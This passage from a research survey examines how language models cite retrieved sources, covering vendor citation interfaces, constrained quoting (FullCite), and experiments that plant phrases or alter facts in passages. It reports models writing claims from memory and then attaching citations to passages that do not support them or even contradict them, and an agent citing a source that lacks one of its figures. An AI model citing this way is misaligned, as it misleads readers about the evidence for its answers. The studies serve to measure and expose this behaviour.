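Google's Gemini API also has a file search tool. Its responses may include the name of the cited file and, for documents with pages, a page number (Google, *File search*). Solovyev and Dwivedi announced the page numbers in May 2026, in *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*. For web results, Google links a segment of the answer to a web address, much as OpenAI does.

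| Interface | What a citation gives from the source | When the model adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, supplied documents | Exact sentences or blocks, with their position | While writing |
| Cohere, accurate mode | Identifier and full text of the document | After the whole answer |
| Cohere, fast mode | Identifier and full text of the document | While writing |
| OpenAI, recommended marker | Identifier and an optional line range | While writing |
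| OpenAI, web search | Address and title | Not stated |
| OpenAI, file search | File identifier and name | Not stated |
| Google Cloud | Address and title, sometimes the retrieved text | Not stated |
| Google Gemini, file search | File name, sometimes a page number | Not stated |

Of these interfaces, only Anthropic's picks out a span within a document and returns its words. A developer can get close to this with the others by supplying very short passages. If each passage is one sentence, its identifier points to that sentence. But the search engine then has to find the right sentence, and the model has to interpret it, without the surrounding context.

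### Letting the model write only what it can copy

A model can also write out the quotation under constrained decoding instead of returning a pointer. An early example is DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick et al., 2022). It gave a quotation along with its answer and restricted the quotation to words from a retrieved document. ReClaim (Xia et al., 2025) extended this to every statement in a longer answer. It alternates between claims and the source text that supports them, and requires a separately trained model for each.

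In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) removed the need for training. Their system, FullCite, works with an ordinary open model. After every claim, the model has to write a citation containing a document's identifier and a snippet quoted word for word from that document.

A finite-state automaton enforces this format. It is a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states, each with its own rule about what may come next:

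- While the model writes a claim, it can use ordinary text.
- While it writes an identifier, it can choose only from the supplied documents.
- While it writes a snippet, it can only continue a stretch of text in the chosen document.

The software applies these rules by blocking tokens, as a citation grammar does. Suppose the model starts a snippet from the joined Harrow Bridge document with "Harrow Bridge". Those words occur twice in the document, so the next word can be "opened" or "carried". If the model writes "carried", the next word has to be "about", then "160,000", and so on until it ends the snippet. The model therefore chooses its evidence almost entirely in the first few words. If it starts copying the wrong sentence, it can stop early or continue, but it can't switch to a better one.

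Snippets must have between 20 and 512 characters. If the model breaks the format or departs from the source, the software discards the output and starts again, up to three times. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.5 after each failure. A word that is ten times as probable as another at a temperature of 1 is about 27 times as probable at 0.7 but less than three times as probable at 2.2, the temperature of the last retry. Higher temperatures help the model avoid repeating a mistake, but they also make it more likely to choose poor words in the claim.

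Yeginbergen and colleagues found that failed quotations often differed from the source by only a few words. In one example, the document has "culturally responsible learning environments" but the model wrote "culturally responsive learning environments", perhaps because that phrase appears in a heading just above. The constrained version would reject this output and start again.

They therefore built another version of FullCite, which they call posthoc. The model writes the snippet without restriction, and software then searches the cited document for the most similar stretch of text and puts it in the snippet's place. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index:

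J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of words in the model's snippet and B is the set of words in the candidate text. The index is the number of words in both sets divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The software accepts a match at 0.7 or above.

Suppose the model quotes passage [2] as "In 2010 the Harrow Bridge carried around 160,000 vehicles a day". The snippet and the source sentence each have 11 distinct words and share 10 of them. Together they have 12 distinct words, so the index is 10/12, or 0.83, and the software replaces the snippet with the source sentence.

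The index gives every word the same weight. If the model had written "2020" instead of "2010" and changed nothing else, the index would again be 0.83. The software would restore the correct year in the quotation but not in the claim beside it. If the claim also had 2020, the reader would see a false statement next to an exact quotation that contradicts it.

This version is very close to Anthropic's design. The model's inexact quotation is used to locate the passage, and the final words come from the document.

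### How well FullCite finds the right words

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared both versions with a third that asked for exact quotations only in the prompt. They used ambiguous questions from ASQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions in 32 fields from ExpertQA. BioASQ already marks the sentences that answer each question. For the other two datasets, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the evidence and the researchers reviewed it by hand.

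They scored the citations with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For documents, precision is the share of cited documents that are correct, and recall is the share of correct documents that the answer cites. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If an answer cites two of five correct documents and no others, precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.57. Snippet F1 measures how well the quotations match the marked evidence. The researchers also used a small language model to measure how similar in meaning each claim was to its quotation.

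With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the results on 580 ASQA questions were as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Prompt only | Constrained | Aligned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document F1 | 33.87 | 74.59 | 80.98 |
| Snippet F1 | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| Similarity of claim and quotation | 56.55 | 51.60 | 52.17 |

Snippet F1 more than quadrupled, but exact copying probably accounts for only a small part of this gain. The enforced versions also require a citation after every claim, and they cited more often. Document F1 more than doubled, although copying words exactly doesn't help the model pick a document. Among correct snippets, word overlap with the marked evidence was almost the same with the prompt (80.63) as with the constraint (80.32). The prompted model already copied fairly accurately when it cited the right text, and enforcement mainly made it cite the right text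 more often.

The drop in similarity is harder to interpret because, without enforcement, a model can adjust a quotation to fit its claim, which makes the two more alike without making the claim better supported. Yeginbergen and colleagues caution that writing the claim and the quotation together is likely to inflate their similarity. With Gemma-3-12B, the other model they tested, similarity on ASQA instead rose from 63.56 with the prompt to 72.16 with the constraint and 73.46 with alignment.

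Enforcement raised snippet F1 in five of the six combinations of model and question set. The exception was Gemma on BioASQ, where the score fell from 28.84 to 20.76 with the constraint and to 20.90 with alignment.

Simpler methods sometimes did better than FullCite. One comparison system wrote an answer without citations, then used a search engine to find matching sentences in the documents. It scored a snippet F1 of 75.07 on ASQA, higher than any version of FullCite, and its quotations are always exact because software copies them. But its similarity score was only 42.93, so many of the quoted sentences may have been about the right subject without matching the claim. ReClaim, run with Qwen3-8B, beat constrained FullCite on all three question sets, though it doesn't identify which document each quotation comes from.

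Forcing the model to copy also produced many failures. If every retry fails, FullCite replies that it cannot answer from the documents. On ASQA, this happened for 56.6% of questions with the constraint and 41.7% with alignment, compared with 0.2% for the prompt. The researchers suspect that the documents often contained no sentence the model could quote as explicit evidence, even though they had already removed about 350 questions for that reason. If the F1 scores exclude the failures, the improvement applies only to questions where copying succeeded. On BioASQ, the constrained version failed on 5.0% of questions.

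The constraint had a mixed effect on the answers. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, the score for correct answers fell from 81.77 with the prompt to 63.88 with the constraint. Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the higher figure because the prompted model often answered these questions without citing anything. But omitting a citation doesn't make a "yes" or "no" more accurate, so the constraint seems to have led to fewer correct answers. On short factual questions from the same set, the constrained version scored higher, at 52.30 against 42.22.

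Enforcing exact quotations did not change which documents the models cited most. Every BioASQ question came with five relevant documents, and with the prompt alone, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two. The share was 83.9% with the constraint and 82.3% with alignment. If the models had cited all five equally, the share would have been 40%. Shuffling the documents would show how much of this difference comes from their position and how much from their content.

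Both models are small, and the researchers note that the findings may not hold for larger models or for models trained to cite. Their automatic measures are only proxies for support, since a quotation can overlap with the marked evidence or resemble the claim in meaning without implying the claim. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, gave high support scores to all three versions and the highest to the aligned one, but people checked only 50 examples.

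### The sentence beside the quotation

Returned spans and constrained copying both guarantee that a quotation occurs in a retrieved document. Like a rule on identifiers, they do not restrict the claim, which the model writes freely before or after the quotation. The record for the Harrow Bridge can therefore contain an exactly quoted sentence about 2010 next to an answer that uses the word "now".

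An exact quotation makes the mistake much easier to notice because the reader sees "In 2010" directly beside "now". If the citation gives only a file name, the reader has to open the file and find the figure. But even with a quotation, the reader has to make the comparison, and an authoritative-looking quotation may discourage some people from doing so.

Small changes of this kind occur in real output. When Willison tested Anthropic's feature on an article about language models, the answer said that 18 organizations now had models ranking higher than the original GPT-4. It left out that the ranking was the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard, which is named in the returned span. The span also begins "I’m relieved that this has changed completely" without explaining "this", so a reader needs the preceding text to check the answer's statement that the "GPT-4 barrier" had been broken.

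An exact quotation can reverse the meaning of its source. Suppose a report contains the sentence "The survey did not show that the bridge is safe for heavy lorries". FullCite sets a minimum length for snippets but doesn't require whole sentences, so the model could quote "the bridge is safe for heavy lorries", which has 36 characters and matches the document word for word. Anthropic's plain-text chunking prevents this cut because it returns at least a full sentence, but it doesn't help when the qualification is in the next sentence.

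Some sentences have no quotation beside them. In the pet shop example, a customer who has just paid asks for a tracking number. The model cites two sentences from the help pages, then adds without a citation that the order "likely hasn't shipped yet". This inference is reasonable, but no returned span supports it.

A system could avoid the problem of freely written sentences by answering only in quotations. But it could not then compare two sources or draw a conclusion that neither states, and its choice of quotations could still mislead.

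## Citations attached after the claim is written

A model that writes a claim freely may take it from a retrieved passage. It may also write the claim from what it learned in training, or from a general impression of all the passages, and then add the identifier of whichever passage looks closest. Wallat and colleagues call this second process post-rationalization. The identifier is still valid, and the citation can be correct because the closest passage often supports the claim, but when it doesn't, the claim is misattributed.

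### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also helped to cause the claim. Support and influence can occur in any combination, as these answers about the Harrow Bridge show:

| Claim and citation | Where the model got the claim | Passage supports it? | Passage influenced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
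| It opened in March 1932 [1]. | It read the date in passage [1]. | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in March 1932 [1]. | It recalled the date from training and cited the passage that matched. | Yes | No |
| It is the busiest bridge in the country [2]. | It guessed this from the traffic figure in passage [2]. | No | Yes |
| It closed for repairs in 1998 [2]. | It recalled a closure from training and cited a passage that mentions the bridge. | No | No |

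The two sentences about March 1932 are identical, so a reader can't tell from the answer which date came from the passage. Only the sentence that took its date from the passage has a faithful citation, because a faithful citation must also be correct.

Passage [1] confirms the opening date whether the model took it from the passage or from memory, so a reader checking only that date may not care which it did. A model that writes from memory and then looks for a matching passage will cite correctly only when a retrieved passage happens to agree with its memory. When none does, the same process produces the sentence about 1998. It can also hide disagreement between passages. If one gave 1932 and another gave 1933, the model could cite the one that fits its memory and leave out the other.

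Some systems are designed to finish the answer first and then run a separate search for sources to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by construction, though they can still be correct. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness. Citation quality depended mainly on retrieval in both designs.

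To find out whether a passage influenced a claim, a researcher has to change the input and rerun the model. If they alter the relevant fact in the cited passage, a faithful model should change its claim or rely on something else. If they add irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Researchers have tried both kinds of change.

### Planted phrases in Command R+

Wallat and colleagues published the first result in December 2024. They tested Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion parameters trained to answer from documents, in four steps:

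1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each, and cited the passages.
2. The researchers took a short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different passage. The phrases averaged two to four tokens, so they stated nothing by themselves.
3. The model answered the same question again with the altered passage in its context.
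4. The researchers checked whether the phrase reappeared in the answer and whether the model now cited the altered passage.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the phrase was in a randomly chosen passage. The share was 57% for relevant passages that the original answer had not cited and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers, and the percentages seem to count only those answers. The 57% figure is therefore the share of altered passages that the model cited in a test designed to prompt such citations. It is not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are post-rationalized, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of "the citations". The researchers also did not run a comparison without the planted phrase, so they could not tell how many of these passages the model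 would have cited anyway.

Command R+, like the newer Cohere model described above, chooses its sources before it writes the answer, but this evidently did not tie the citations to the content of those sources.

### The same test with a control

In September 2026 Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and added the missing comparison. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web text. Their rule was one citation per sentence, so each sentence counted as one claim with one source.

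From each claim they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters and put them at the end of another passage. The passage that the model had originally cited stayed in the context. There were three variants:

- Uncited passage: the words went into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. This was the main measure.
- Passage cited elsewhere: the words went into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence.
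- Unrelated passage: the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question, and put the words there.

They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original claim, using the Jaccard index with a minimum of 0.3, and checked whether it cited the altered passage. They also measured how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words, and subtracted:

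Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

P(cite | planted) is the share of claims for which the model cites the passage when it contains the planted words, and P(cite | control) is the share when it does not. Attr is the part of the citation rate that the planted words caused.

For an uncited passage, the control rate must be zero. Deleting the four words restores the original prompt, and because the model always generated its most probable token, it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. For unrelated passages, the researchers had to run the control. Across all their models, it produced a citation in 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

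| Dataset | Uncited passage | 95% confidence interval | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 10.4% to 17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) | 6.2% to 12.0% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 (14.8%) | 11.8% to 18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 (2.9%) | 1.8% to 3.9% | 2.1% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the Wikipedia rate at roughly one citation in seven, but the three Wikipedia datasets together give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. The rate for RAGTruth is much lower, and the study can't show whether the cause is its web text, its longer answers or something else. Planting the words in an unrelated passage had a smaller effect, but on NQ it still moved the citation for more than one claim in ten.

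One NQ question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage [1], an article about him that mentions the role. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage [4], a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode, and ran the model again. The model still named Ledger but now cited passage [4], even though the article about him was still in the context.

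### Why a rate of 90% was an artifact

In the variant with passages cited elsewhere, Khan and Bhuyan also scored the answers more loosely, counting a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the new answer. By this count, the model cited between 78.9% and 89.6% of the altered passages. Without the control, this would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization.

But the researchers chose these passages because the original answer cited them. Without the planted words, the model cited all of them, including 69 of 69 on NQ and 623 of 623 on RAGTruth. Attr was therefore negative, between −10.4 and −21.1 percentage points. Planting the words made the model somewhat less likely to cite the passage, perhaps because any edit can change the answer.

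The stricter count, which includes only the sentence that matches the original claim, did show an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate, and the effect there was 10.6 points, compared with 2.9 for passages the answer had not cited. The model may therefore be more likely to add citations to a passage it already cites.

Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure for this kind of passage also lacked a control, and it's unclear how much of it would remain after subtracting a control rate. The filter on reappearing phrases is a weak safeguard. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, with nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them before.

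### Training a model to find correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then ran the test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, using software to reward final answers that matched a reference. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on citations.

The table gives the share of claims for which each model followed words planted in an uncited passage:

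| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Only one of the twelve differences from the original model was statistically significant. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth, but this difference was not significant under the looser count or with unrelated passages. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it would probably have detected a halving of the rate on NQ but could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. A large benefit from answer-only rewards therefore looks unlikely. This conclusion does not cover rewards for the citations themselves, which a later section discusses.

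The models also answered different questions. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the original model and 26% and 33% for R-Search. The comparison excludes these replies and answers in the wrong format. If Search-R1 declined the questions on which citing is hardest, its rate is too favorable. Comparing only the questions that all four models answered would remove this problem.

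The agents were also working in an unfamiliar setting. They had learned to run several searches, but in this test each received five fixed passages and a single turn. This kept the evidence equal, but it may explain some of the refusals, since an agent that would normally search again couldn't. The result doesn't show how the agents cite passages they have found themselves. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the researchers had no model trained on the same data by other means.

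### What following a planted phrase shows

The 14.0% on NQ measures how easily matching words can redirect a citation, not how often ordinary citations are wrong. In an ordinary retrieval set, nobody has planted anything, and the passage that shares the claim's wording is usually the one that states it, so a model that cites by matching words will often cite correctly.

The other 86% of claims could also include post-rationalized citations. Suppose a model recalls the opening date of the Harrow Bridge and cites passage [1] because its words match best. After someone plants "opened in March 1932" in passage [3], passage [1] may still be the best match, so the citation doesn't change. The model passes the test although it never used the passage. The rate is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for post-rationalization in ordinary use.

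The planted words also change what the passage contains. In the Heath Ledger case, the cartoon summary mentions the Joker and, after the change, ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and a lenient grader might accept the altered passage as partial support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but did not check by hand how many cases it covers. That reading is less plausible for passages unrelated to the question. The planted words were always at the end of the passage, so their position may also have contributed to the effect.

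The model may have taken Ledger's name from passage [1] and then attached the wrong marker, so even a clear case doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

### Changing the fact in the passages

A more direct test of memory is to change the fact in the passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and its passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, then asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory. They discarded most answers that gave both numbers or neither.

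When the founding date of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866 in the source passages, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. When the year of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model answered 1967, which is false but faithfully cited.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
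| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Every citation on a claim from memory was wrong, because the researchers had removed the original number from all the passages. This is the clearest evidence that a model can write a claim from memory and attach a valid citation to a passage that contradicts it.

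How often it happens depends on how far the false number is from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the small changes are closer to a real disagreement between memory and a source. The first results were also inflated because the researchers had left the original number in the passages' titles, where the model could read it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

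A model doesn't always use a fact it has memorized. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number for 220 of 425 claims, but when shown an altered passage, it gave the passage's number for 191 of those 220. In practice, though, memory and passages usually agree, and this test can't show which of them produced the claim when they do.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment check could not distinguish claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. They argue that no such check can, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Their argument holds for ordinary passages, where a correct but unfaithful citation will pass any test of support. It doesn't explain their result, because the passages cited in their test gave a different number from the claims made from memory. An accurate classifier should have caught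 the contradiction, so the one they used must have been weak.

A researcher can also remove passages one at a time and see whether the answer changes. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this for one question and found that one cited passage had little influence while seven uncited passages changed the output. But they labelled a passage influential if its score reached the median for that question, and they let the model cite at most two of ten passages. Under those rules, many influential passages were almost certain to go uncited.

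### Tracing the choice inside a model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the origin of a citation in the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model one document and one question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and asked it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a similar sentence about something else.

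They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other at a chosen point. To measure the effect, they took the model's raw score for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, minus its score for a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. Call this difference L:

Score = (L patched − L irrelevant) / (L relevant − L irrelevant)

A score of 1 means the copied values fully restore the tendency to cite, and a score of 0 means they have no effect.

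No single component controlled whether the model added a citation. Disrupting one attention head, a part of the model that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Many components have to work together, so preventing a citation is easier than inducing one. An important signal arose where the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, swapping the model's internal values at its word "Uganda" between runs was enough to turn the citation on or off.

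van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that the decision to cite may run alongside the writing of the answer instead of following from it. Their interventions support some separation. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, and weakening a smaller set removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones.

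But the experiment was likely to find name matching, because the irrelevant documents differed from the relevant ones mainly in their names. A harder test would use a document such as "Uganda lies in East Africa", which has the right name but not the answer. The researchers also did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. And because the model had only one document, the experiment tested whether it would cite but did not test how it chooses between passages.

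Details unrelated to a document's content can also affect how models cite it. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labelling documents as written by a person or by a language model changed citation quality by 3% to 18%. The three models tested favored documents labelled as human-written.

A model's memory may contribute to correct citations as well as bad ones. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined two Llama models as they wrote source numbers in long reports. It found that activity in the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, was stronger for correct citations than for wrong ones. Having memorized a fact may make it easier for a model to recognize a passage that states it. But this activity is only an indirect sign of memory, and it doesn't show where the claim came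 from.

Such signals are also too weak to flag individual citations reliably. The best detector from Dassen and colleagues would rank a wrong citation as more suspicious than a correct one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 8-billion-parameter model, two-thirds of the citations the detector flagged were correct.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Size does not obviously solve the problem, since the much larger Command R+ has it too and claims from memory became more common as the Qwen models grew. But in about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false number from the passages and the one it had memorized, and warned that the source might be wrong. Smaller models almost never did this.

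*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) tests whether stronger models cite all the documents needed for a correct answer. One example concerns the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004, so a complete citation needs both. The researchers counted only questions the model had answered correctly, which separates poor citing from poor answers.

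GPT-5.2, the best model in the test but no longer a leading one, found all the evidence when a single document was enough. On MuSiQue, where the answer depends on a chain of two to four documents, it cited 87.0% of the evidence, compared with 76.1% for Qwen3-32B. The models usually cited the document that contained the words of the answer and were more likely to miss earlier documents in the chain.

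This pattern fits a preference for matching words, but it doesn't prove post-rationalization, because a model can use a document without citing it. The strongest models also cited almost perfectly when the answer was only "yes" or "no" and shared no wording with the evidence, so they don't depend on copied words alone. On MuSiQue, models cited more completely when they had probably seen the relevant facts in training, which again suggests memory can help.

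None of these studies tested whether the best closed models follow planted words or altered facts. Abbas and colleagues say they left such models out partly because they lacked access to token probabilities, but only their method of detecting memory claims needs them. Changing a fact or planting a phrase requires only control over the passages, which developers have when they supply their own documents through an API. If the model's answers vary from run to run, though, the control rate for an uncited passage is no longer zero by construction, and researchers would have to measure it.

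## When the available passages cannot carry the claim

In most of the experiments above, the retrieval set contained a passage the model could have cited to support the claim. Sometimes the set contains no such passage. The passages that a sentence cites form a set E ⊆ D. If no choice of E states or implies everything in the sentence, any citation the model adds will misattribute at least part of the claim. To avoid that, the model has to weaken the sentence, leave it uncited or search again.

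### When the search misses the evidence

Suppose a user asks whether the Harrow Bridge is safe for heavy lorries. An inspection report in the collection contains the answer, but the search returns only the three passages on the opening, the traffic and the rust. A model that writes "The bridge is unsafe for heavy lorries [3]" is citing the closest passage it has, but that passage doesn't mention lorries or load limits. citeformer's REQUIRED policy prevents the model from leaving the sentence uncited, though a missing citation would at least have warned the reader.

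*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) traces such failures to the way search engines rank text. Many of them convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, and rank the passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The retrieval score is high when two texts are about the same things. It doesn't measure whether one implies the other, so "The bridge is safe for lorries" and "The bridge is not safe for lorries" would probably both rank near the top.

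Models can score much lower when a search misses a page they need. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about visual evidence in long documents, once with the correct pages and once with the top three pages from a search. When those three included every correct page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the correct pages alone. When a correct page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Two older Gemini models did badly even when the search found every correct page, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 25.9 points lower. In 87% of the two models' errors with complete evidence, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

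A model could decline to answer when the evidence is missing, but it is less likely to do so when the passages come close to an answer. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats or should not be used with. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell", and came with a page about the drug. Some pages named the disease, some named only its broader family, and some named neither. For lovastatin, for example, the disease is familial hyperlipidemia and the broader family is hyperlipidemia.

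| Model | Declined: disease named | Declined: family only | Declined: neither | Answers correct: family only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% | 53.3% |

The three groups contained different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also took 130 pages that named the disease and made two edited versions of each. In one they replaced the disease's name with the name of its family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models declined 17.4 percentage points less often when given the family name than when the sentences were deleted. Telling the models to decline when a page names only a broad category did not solve the problem, and neither did using a 14-billion-parameter model.

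The study didn't measure citations, and a model choosing from a list of specific diseases might make a guess that it wouldn't make in its own words. But the same pattern would be hard for a reader to spot in a cited answer. If passage [1] contained only "opened in the early 1930s", the sentence "It opened in March 1932 [1]" would cite the right passage on the right subject but give a more precise date than the passage supports.

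Models can also take an answer from a suggestion in the prompt. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), four open models received on-topic text that lacked the answer, along with a wrong candidate answer. Among the replies that gave an answer, 58.6% named the candidate when the prompt presented it tentatively and 81.8% when the prompt presented it confidently. With partial evidence, the shares fell to 29.5% and 53.2%. Partial evidence can therefore make a model less likely to repeat a suggested wrong answer, even though it also makes the model more likely to answer.

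Some systems decline reliably, at least on small tests. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) describes a system, restricted to retrieved evidence, that declined all 12 questions its collection could not answer. With so few questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in five. A version of the search that followed links between related entities retrieved more passages that looked plausible but did not support the claim. According to the study, this makes it harder for the system to recognize when it should decline.

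### Claims that need several passages

The sentence "The Harrow Bridge was 78 years old when it carried 160,000 vehicles a day" requires the opening date from passage [1], the traffic count from passage [2] and a subtraction. If the format allows only one marker per sentence, as in Khan and Bhuyan's tests, the model can't cite this sentence properly.

Claims that need several passages also depend more heavily on the search. If the search finds each necessary passage 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds both of two passages 81% of the time and all of four only 66% of the time.

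Even when all the evidence is present, a model may cite the wrong combination of sentences. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a summary of a government report on data privacy. One statement drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to cite cited 303, 305 and 306, omitting a necessary sentence and adding an irrelevant one.

Citing more text helps with omissions but adds irrelevant material. When Chuang and colleagues generated several citations for each statement and always kept the longest, recall on questions that draw on several documents rose from 60.8 to 66.5, but precision fell from 77.9 to 73.6. Across a wider set of tasks, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 139.8 tokens.

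A well-supported fact can hide the lack of support for another fact in the same sentence. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a research agent's note stating that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The note cited PwC's press release, which contains the $1 billion figure but not the percentage. The agent had taken the percentage from a LinkedIn post and another article, and cited neither.

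Sometimes citing every source is still not enough to support a claim. One research report claimed that three techniques, used together, would let very large models grow without becoming slow. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that the sources showed savings from each technique in particular settings, but none tested the three together. A checker that split the claim into parts could find support for every part and miss that the model drew the combined conclusion itself.

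### Where the passage is cut

Before a search, software usually divides documents into passages, and a cut can separate a fact from the words that give it meaning. Suppose a longer document about the Harrow Bridge contains these sentences:

- The Harrow Bridge has two decks.
- In 2010 it carried about 160,000 vehicles a day.
- The count includes traffic in the tunnel beside it.

If each sentence is a separate passage, a model that cites the traffic figure returns a sentence that does not name the bridge. A reader who sees only that sentence can't tell what "it" refers to or that the count includes the tunnel. The claim "The Harrow Bridge carried 160,000 vehicles a day in 2010" is wrong even though the quotation is exact.

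*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example involving a person named Alberic III. One sentence contained his name, and the sentences after it described the relationship needed to answer the question. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with his name, which did not support the answer. When the researchers grouped the sentences into a paragraph, one citation covered both the name and the relationship.

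They then measured the effect of passage size across four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The models answered 585 questions with the whole source document in the prompt, so a search could not miss anything. Only the size of the numbered blocks changed, from 1 to 32 sentences. Because larger blocks bring in more text, the researchers compared statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

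| Sentences cited | F1 with the smallest blocks compared | Best block size | F1 at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 (1 sentence) | 2 sentences | 0.588 |
| 4–7 | 0.507 (1 sentence) | 4 sentences | 0.687 |
| 8–15 | 0.372 (1 sentence) | 8 sentences | 0.667 |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (2 sentences) | 4 sentences | 0.677 |

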